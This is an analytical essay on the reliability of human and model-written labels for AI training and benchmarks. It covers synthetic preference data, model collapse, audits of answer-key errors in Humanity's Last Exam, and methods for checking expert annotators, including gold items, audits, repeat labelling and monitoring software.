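Randomly swapped labels are a poor imitation of labels copied from a chatbot, because a chatbot's mistakes follow a pattern. To test real model-written labels, Driss and colleagues took 155,577 preferences from users of Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and had Gemini 3 Flash judge the same pairs. They then trained small reward models on 45,000 human labels, 110,000 Gemini labels, or both.

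With ordinary training, the human labels gave the best results, although there were fewer than half as many of them as Gemini labels. Adding the Gemini labels brought no improvement. The mixture did best only after Driss and colleagues used a small, high-quality set of examples to learn how much weight to give each training example. Model-made labels can therefore contain useful information that ordinary training misses. However, both test sets rely at least partly on human judgments, which may favor the human labels.

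In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable verdict on model-made data by comparing it with human data at equal budgets instead of equal numbers of labels. They assumed that a human preference costs $1.30 and calculated that a synthetic one costs about one cent for general questions and two cents for summaries. Models wrote the synthetic questions and answers and also chose between the answers. The researchers trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, then had another model compare their answers with reference answers.

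Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget tested for both, up to $1,000. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or got worse. Results with human data improved more slowly but didn't level off. With $13,000 of human labels, two of the three models beat their best synthetic-data results on general questions, though none did on summaries.

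Shared errors would produce a plateau, since every additional label repeats the same judge's mistakes. But Banerjee and colleagues used a single small model to write all the answers, so a lack of variety in those answers could also explain the plateau. Using a model to judge the results is another possible weakness. The judging model agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other, but modest agreement may not rule out a shared bias toward model-written text.

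The price difference is much larger for specialists. At the $50 per comparison assumed earlier, $13,000 buys 260 expert labels or more than a million synthetic examples. A developer might reasonably buy either or a mix, but would have no good reason to pay the expert price for 260 labels copied from a model.

### Whether copied labels cause model collapse

Some people worry that model-written labels will lead to model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines collapse as the decline of generative models when developers train each new generation on more and more AI-generated data.

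The experiments behind this worry trained models on generated text, images or numbers. In a well-known one, described in *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on the previous one's output. The error on real text rose at first, then settled between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's. Later generations also produced text that the first model would never generate.

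Rare material disappears first. Suppose one text in 100 mentions an unusual drug reaction. A sample of 100 texts will leave it out 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample cannot recover it. Small errors also accumulate. In the simplest mathematical version, a researcher fits a bell curve to some data, draws new data from the curve, discards the old data and repeats. The average drifts further from the true one because no real data remain to correct it.

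A preference label works differently because it contains no text for a model to imitate. When an annotator copies a chatbot's choice, the two answers in the dataset, usually both written by models, stay the same. The copied choice affects which answer the developer rewards. This can make a chatbot wordier or less careful about drug interactions, but any biased judge can cause the same harm, and it can happen in a single round of training.

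Labels could still form a loop of their own if contractors copied ChatGPT's choices, OpenAI trained the next ChatGPT on them, and the contractors then copied the new version. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) analyzes such a loop in simple linear models, where each generation's labeller provides the labels for the next. Annotation would match this only if almost no one submitted honest labels.

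Keeping old data also makes a large difference. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions of model collapse assume that developers delete all their data after each generation, which real developers don't do. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) derives a condition that separates collapse from stability when training treats real and generated data alike. A developer that doesn't know which of its labels came from a chatbot is in a similar position, although the proof concerns bell curves rather than reward models.

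Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Under one of them, any increase in error counts, while another requires the error to grow without limit. They think developers can readily avoid the catastrophic versions, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously. That loss matters for expert annotation because developers often hire specialists for those cases. The risk is greater when contributors have a chatbot write rubrics, explanations or ideal answers, because a developer may train directly on that text, and it tends to be more uniform than what people write.

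### Wrong answers in a test

A faulty label in training data conflicts with sound labels on similar items. If a test's answer key is wrong on a question, every model that answers it correctly loses a point, and adding more questions with the same error rate doesn't correct the score.

Random errors in the key usually leave the ranking of models intact, even when they make the scores too low. With the accuracies assumed earlier, a model that is right 75% of the time will score 67.5% against a key written by experts, and one that is right 90% of the time will score 78%.

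If the experts had copied their answer key from the weaker model, that model would score 100% and the better one 70%. The developer would then choose the weaker model on evidence that looked overwhelming.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

The best-studied test of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions in dozens of subjects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the company behind Bulba Experts, created it. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

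FutureHouse, a research organization, checked the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature and found about 29% of them incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

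*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark's makers checked its answers. Before release, they had students from leading American universities work through samples of 200 questions. Organizers, authors and auditors then discussed each suspected error until they agreed. After a first round of corrections, the makers estimated that experts would dispute 15.4% of the answers. With a sample of 200, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 10% to 20%.

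In response to the criticism, the makers also organized a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found a disagreement rate of about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the gap between the makers' figure and FutureHouse's may therefore come from the counting rule. The makers argue that a single reviewer can miss a decades-old paper that proves the question's author right. That is fair, but their procedure also considers the view of the author, who has a reason to defend the question.

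Their other arguments are weaker. They say that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and are hard to confirm in the literature, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. Both may be true, but the same paper says every question has a solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

The way the makers selected questions probably increased the share of errors. They accepted a question only if leading models failed it, and a question with a wrong answer in the key almost always passes that check. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000 of them. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong answer in the key and the models never gave that same answer, those 2,100 questions would make up 16% of the 13,000. Developers who pay experts to write questions that models fail face the same problem.

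*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) later examined 99 physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Others had more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue assumed a limit of ten million load cycles, although one million is an equally standard choice.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, is the broadest revision of Humanity's Last Exam. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation, and several models attempted each question eight times. Alibaba's experts then made the final decision. For questions that seemed repairable, two teams of specialists independently proposed corrections. Of the questions, 668 passed unchanged, 1,143 needed revision and 689 remained uncertain.

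These figures don't mean that only 27% of the original questions were sound. Many of the revisions affected only the explanation, which has no effect on a model's score, and the team left a question in the uncertain group when it lacked the expertise to decide. The scores give a better idea of how many revisions mattered:

| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam | Revised questions, before | Revised questions, after |
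|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The last two columns cover only text questions whose wording or answer changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on those questions and 10 points on the whole exam, so they must make up about 26% of the exam. The same calculation gives between 24% and 29% for the other models. These shares are close to FutureHouse's figure for biology and chemistry, though the Alibaba team also counted repairs to formatting and missing information.

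Correcting the errors changed the scores a lot but not the order of the seven models in the full comparison, although GPT-5.2 narrowed its gap with Gemini from seven points to five. The improvement in scores may be somewhat overstated, because disagreement with models helped to identify suspicious questions and models helped to propose repairs. If the experts sometimes accepted a wrong answer that many models gave, those models would get credit for it on the corrected exam.

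None of these audits shows whether fatigue, model use or lack of skill caused the errors. Zhai and colleagues sort defects into 19 types, such as incorrect answers, missing information and faulty notation, but the same type of defect can have different causes. A chemist might leave out a necessary condition because they were tired, were working outside their specialty or had pasted in a chatbot's draft.

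Copying is a less likely cause of wrong answers here than in ordinary annotation. If an author had copied a wrong answer from one of the models used in the difficulty check, that model would probably have given the same answer again, and the question would have failed the check. Authors could still have copied from other models or used a chatbot to write the explanation. To tell the causes apart, the makers would need to know how long each author had been working, which tools they used and how well they knew the topic.

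## Checking experts when few are available

A project with only three cardiologists has to use the same people to label and to check, so checking takes time away from labeling. Whether a check is worth that time depends on which faults it can find and how many items it takes to find them.

### Gold items

Gold items quickly expose people who aren't trying. Suppose a manager gives each annotator ten two-option gold items and flags anyone who gets six or fewer right. This rule catches 83% of people who click at random, and wrongly flags about 1% of experts who are right 90% of the time.

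Smaller differences take far more items. To tell an annotator with accuracy p₁ from a standard of p₀, a manager needs about

n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

items. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. It takes about 85 items to tell an annotator who is right 80% of the time from a 90% standard. With the accuracies assumed earlier, it takes about 113 to tell someone who copies a model from an honest expert. With only 20 items and a pass mark of 18, 21% of the 80% annotators would pass and 32% of the 90% annotators would fail.

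The entrance test in *SIQA* (2026), a project on the quality of scientific images, used 30 images. Annotators passed if their ratings had a rank correlation above 0.8 with the consensus ratings of senior colleagues. With so few images, an annotator whose true correlation is 0.8 could easily score anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9.

Experts also have to make the gold items. If three specialists must agree on each answer, 85 half-hour comparisons cost $12,750 at $100 an hour, and 85 two-hour problems cost $51,000. Each annotator who takes the test adds $4,250 in paid time for the comparisons or $17,000 for the problems.

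A simpler method is to add an error to an item that is already sound. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into sentences from AI-written research reports, for example by reversing cause and effect. They only had to confirm that each change had introduced an error, which is much easier than verifying an open-ended claim. They hid these altered sentences, called gold items, among the claims they gave to PhD students, who were judging reports on questions in their own specialties. The students knew that full pay depended on passing hidden tests, but they got only 60.8% of the gold items right.

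That figure probably understates how well they did the ordinary work. Of the 143 gold items in the final test set, 120 contained an inserted error, whereas only 27% of the other claims were unsupported. Someone who rejected every claim would have got 84% of the gold items right. An expert who catches 55% of errors and accepts 90% of sound claims would score 61% on the gold items and 81% on the other claims. A manager who tests experts on items with inserted errors should therefore count missed errors and false alarms separately.

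### Random audits

An audit needs no prepared answers. A second expert simply judges a random sample of finished work. If a share f of the labels is faulty and the auditor recognises every fault, the chance that n audited items include at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 10% of labels are faulty, checking 20 items will find at least one fault 88% of the time. *AIMS.au* (2025), a project that labelled company statements on modern slavery, checked ten statements a week for its simpler questions. At the same fault rate, checking ten items would find at least one fault 65% of the time.

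An audit that finds no faults is only weak evidence that an annotator's work is good. If 20 sampled items show no fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper confidence limit). If the true rate is 10%, an auditor who recognises every fault has an 88% chance of finding at least one in 20 items, but an auditor who recognises only half of them has a 64% chance. An auditor who uses the same chatbot as the annotator would miss nearly all the errors copied from it.

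The manager also has to decide what to do when a check finds errors. The *MultiWorldBench* (2026) project, whose annotators judged videos, inspected 20% of each batch and reassigned the whole batch to another annotator if more than 10% of the inspected labels were wrong. In a batch of 100, that means three or more errors among the 20 inspected labels. The rule would catch a batch with 20 faulty labels 82% of the time, but one with ten faulty labels only 32% of the time. It also works only if another annotator is available.

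Auditors should review a random sample if the aim is to estimate an error rate, because they will pick suspicious items if they choose for themselves. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) describes a system in which a model labels cells in tissue images and an expert reviews a uniformly random sample, correcting the model's labels where necessary. Correcting a displayed label is quick, but seeing it may sway the reviewer. When the choice is between two answers, hiding the first label until the auditor has chosen adds almost no work.

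### Asking the same expert again

If there is no second expert, the first can judge some of the same items again weeks later. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) calls consistency between the two rounds stability, and distinguishes it from reproducibility (whether other people give the same label) and accuracy. Annotators need stability to do well on the other two, but they may be stable and still wrong.

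An expert can be very consistent over time when the work is formulaic. For *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one scholar analysed the grammar of medieval inventories from Marseille, in which the same phrases recur. Across 286 repeated decisions made weeks or months apart, the scholar chose the same part of speech 99.3% of the time. The paper notes that consistency is easiest on repeated phrases, and that a second annotator might not have agreed with the scholar's choices.

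Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each with one of seven story functions. Months later, the same expert divided the myths in much the same places but labelled the segments differently.

Annotators can also agree with themselves much more than with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two texts on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again with the texts in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. But agreement between annotators on similarity of meaning was only 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

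Repeat labelling finds slips and misses fixed mistakes. Suppose an expert is wrong on 15% of two-option items. On 10% of all items the cause is an outdated guideline, so the expert makes the same mistake every time. The rest are random slips. This expert will repeat the earlier answer on 90.6% of items. If the manager assumes that every error is a slip, the estimated accuracy is

½ + ½ √(2 × 0.906 − 1) = 0.95

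so the expert appears to be right 95% of the time instead of 85%. Someone who copies a consistent chatbot would look better still.

Forhad and Shi (2026) wrongly argue in *Deep Active Re-Labeling* that asking one expert several times is equivalent to asking several experts. They use 20% of the labelling budget to have the same person relabel suspicious items. They assume in their mathematical argument that errors are rare and independent, which fits misclicks but not errors caused by an outdated guideline.

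The second judgment also has to be blind. About a month after their main study, Huang and colleagues asked their experts to label claims again, and the experts gave the same verdict 92.7% of the time. But they could see several models' verdicts, which would have helped them reach the same answer twice.

### Where a second label helps most

A developer with money for some second labels could spread them evenly or save them for doubtful items. One way to find doubtful items is to compare the first expert's label with a model's. The four plans below use the assumed accuracies, 400 items and $50 per expert label:

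| Plan | Expert labels | Cost | Final labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert per item | 400 | $20,000 | 85.0% |
| Second expert only where the first disagrees with the model | 530 | $26,500 | 91.4% |
| Two experts on every item, model breaks ties | 800 | $40,000 | 91.4% |
| Two experts on every item, third expert breaks ties | 902 | $45,100 | 93.9% |

The second and third plans give identical labels because a second expert can't change the majority when the first expert and the model agree. Not asking a second expert in those cases saves the developer $13,500.

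The cheaper plan misses the 15 items on which the first expert and the model make the same mistake, because the second expert never sees them. If the first expert copied the developer's model, the two would never disagree, so the developer would buy no second labels and accuracy would be 75%. The developer should therefore also send the second expert a random sample of the items on which the first expert and the model agree. If the first expert copied the model, an honest second expert would disagree with about 13 of 40 sampled labels, compared with about eight if the first expert was honest too.

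More formal methods have the same problem. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes a method in which a model labels the items it is confident about and experts label the rest. The method guarantees, with high probability, that the share of wrong labels stays below a chosen limit. But the guarantee assumes the experts' labels are correct, so it doesn't cover mistakes by experts who are tired, unqualified or copying.

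Crowd projects can buy more labels for an item when annotators disagree. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), at least three people labelled each image, and the project added more, up to nine, when too few agreed. Narrow specialties have too few experts for this method.

In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach, predicting which repeat labels will disagree with the majority and cancelling them in advance. In simulations on two image datasets, this removed over 35% of repeat labels and kept more than 99.9% of the majority labels. The method makes sense for simple images and large workforces, but on a panel of two annotators who copy their answers and one honest cardiologist, it would learn to cancel the cardiologist's votes.

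Second labels aren't always the best use of the money. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested how well a few labels predict a full panel's votes on emotions in dialogue. Spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 comparisons. This may suit training data, where a model can average over many similar items. A single wrong answer does more harm in a test's answer key, and predicting a panel's votes is different from finding the right answer.

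### Tasks that more people can check

Changing the task can save more expert time than carefully choosing which items to check. If a tax lawyer writes only "the client owes $41,200", another tax lawyer has to redo the work. If the lawyer submits a spreadsheet with each deduction and rate in its own cell, software can check the arithmetic and the reviewer can concentrate on whether each deduction applies. A mathematician can submit a proof that a program such as Lean checks line by line. The program can't check whether the formal statement matches the original question, so a person still has to compare the two.

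Most medical and legal judgments don't reduce to a calculation, but a project can often divide them into parts that different people can check. In the warfarin example, any careful reader can check whether an answer mentions bleeding, and a pharmacist can confirm that the two drugs interact. The project needs the cardiologist only to judge whether the advice suits this patient.

In *CleanPatrick* (2025), a study of errors in an image dataset, crowd workers and experts agreed on 96% of images when judging whether an image was off-topic or nearly identical to another, but on 67% when judging whether it had the wrong label. A project that gave the first two checks to crowd workers would lose little and could save its experts' time for the third. Dividing up the checking has a risk, though, because an answer can pass every small check and still be bad advice overall.

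### Written reasons and discussion

A written reason helps most when it cites a source that others can look up. If an annotator writes only "A is safer", a reviewer has nothing to check. With a guideline's title and page number, a non-specialist can confirm that the guideline supports the claim. A chatbot can also write a plausible reason, sometimes with a false reference, but false references are easy to discover.

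In a live discussion, a colleague can ask an annotator why the dose matters or what would change the answer. Someone who pasted in a verdict may struggle to answer. Half an hour with two specialists costs $100, so a project can't discuss every item. If two experts label all 400 items and discuss only the 102 on which they disagree, the discussions will cost $10,200.

Discussion can also produce agreement without improving the labels. In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) criticise researchers who have annotators talk until kappa reaches a required level, and would rather use low agreement to find unclear definitions. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues saw that annotators whose specialty didn't quite match the subject often deferred to the person who knew it better, which could raise agreement without raising accuracy.

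Before two experts discuss a case, each should record a label so that the developer keeps their independent judgments. Neither should win by arguing longer. *Thomson* (2026) recommends sending deadlocks to a neutral expert and starting a project with a batch full of borderline cases so that disagreements appear early.

*Finch* (2025), which built a test from finance and accounting tasks, took more than 700 expert hours of annotation and review, or more than $70,000 at the $100 hourly rate assumed here. Models flagged possible problems and people verified them. A team of five revised about 40% of the tasks at least once, and more than 20 tasks went through three or more rounds.

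### Permitting and recording model use

A developer can also allow annotators to use models and record how they use them. A ban gives people a reason to hide their use, although some admit it anyway. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, nine of the 44 researchers who had seen model-written answers said that workers had told them about using a model. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest documenting the tool, the kind of help it gave and how much the worker relied on it. If the developer builds a model into the annotation software, it can record the use of that model without relying on annotators' memory or honesty, although they can still open another one.

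The main danger is that people accept the model's suggestions too readily. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowd workers labeled quotations from community discussions by theme. A majority of annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw those labels first. Annotators who saw the labels felt more confident but worked no faster.

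The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Its F1 score against the human labels (1 is perfect) was 0.47 when the annotators had worked alone and 0.79 when they had seen its suggestions. With the suggestions, the theme that people based vaccine decisions on data went from four quotations to 19. The questions were subjective, and experts might resist the suggestions more.

Studies of doctors suggest that experience reduces the influence of wrong AI suggestions but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among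 inexperienced ones.

Training in the use of AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound recommendations, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

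Average accuracy can hide this effect. Suppose an expert who is right 85% of the time sees the suggestions of a model that is right 75% of the time. If the expert's accuracy rises to 97% when the model is right and falls to 45% when it is wrong, overall accuracy is 84%, almost the same as before. But the expert and the model now make the same mistake on about 14% of items instead of 4%, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that a label is correct.

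Huang and colleagues had better results with a different order of work. Their experts first judged each claim alone, then saw a model's verdict with its evidence and decided whether to change their own. The first round of this produced the following results on the 143 gold items:

| Expert alone | Model | Items | Expert right after seeing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
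| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts took most of the good advice and rejected most of the bad. Their accuracy rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, and after two more rounds with stronger models it reached 90.9%. The three later rounds together took about a third of the total expert time. The project used more than 400 expert hours, paid at an average of about $30 an hour.

The model was wrong on 27% of these items, close to the 30% in the later part of the mammogram experiment, yet it misled the experts much less often. Committing to an answer first may have protected them, or the model's written evidence may have made its mistakes easier to spot. But explanations don't reliably help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that they sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, and that people defer more when advice is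 hard to verify. No group looked at the claims again without a model, so some of the improvement could also have come from the second look.

Specialists may gain little from a model's help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, model suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. A developer that permits model use should therefore have the expert answer first, lock that answer, and then show the model's. It can use the locked answer as independent evidence and the revised one as the final label.

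### Monitoring software

Some companies go further and require annotators to run monitoring software, as one of Dzieza's interviewees found. Such programs can record which windows are open, take screenshots and log typing. These records can reveal things that checks on finished labels can't, such as a chatbot window that opens before every click, or somebody working through a borrowed account from another country. They can also show that a lawyer whose prose looks machine-written wrote it without a chatbot. Companies that pay by the hour have another reason to use the software, because they want proof that people are working.

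The software is easy to evade, though, because it can't detect a phone next to the keyboard. It may therefore catch only careless copiers.

Screenshots pose an unusually high privacy risk when the annotators are experts. A hospital doctor who annotates in the evening may have patient records open on the same laptop, and a lawyer may have a client's confidential documents. A screenshot would copy these to a company that has no right to them and might protect them poorly, as Scale AI did with its lists of suspected cheats. European Union law also requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, which is hard to reconcile with recording a whole screen.

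Monitoring can also lead to wrongful dismissals, for example of a specialist who opened a chatbot only to translate an email. Suppose that 20 of 200 specialists copy from a chatbot, and that the software flags 80% of them along with 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 16 copiers and nine honest specialists, so more than a third of those flagged will be innocent.

Even accurate monitoring may drive away people whom the project can't replace. If two of ten qualified specialists copy their labels and the company removes both, eight remain. If three of those eight then leave because they dislike being watched, the project has five, too few for two separate panels of three. Those who leave will probably be the ones with the best alternatives, such as a busy practice.

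Less intrusive versions keep some of the benefit. The company can log only what happens inside its own annotation page, or lend the annotator a separate computer. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest using such logs to interpret the data rather than to exclude people. If a project does exclude someone, it can limit the harm by setting the grounds in advance and checking how much the exclusion changes the results. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), 46 contractors, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant subject, graded documents at $35 an hour, and a separate team could remove people only for reasons such as failed attention checks or low agreement. The team removed one person, and restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. Removing one person from a panel of three could change the result far more.
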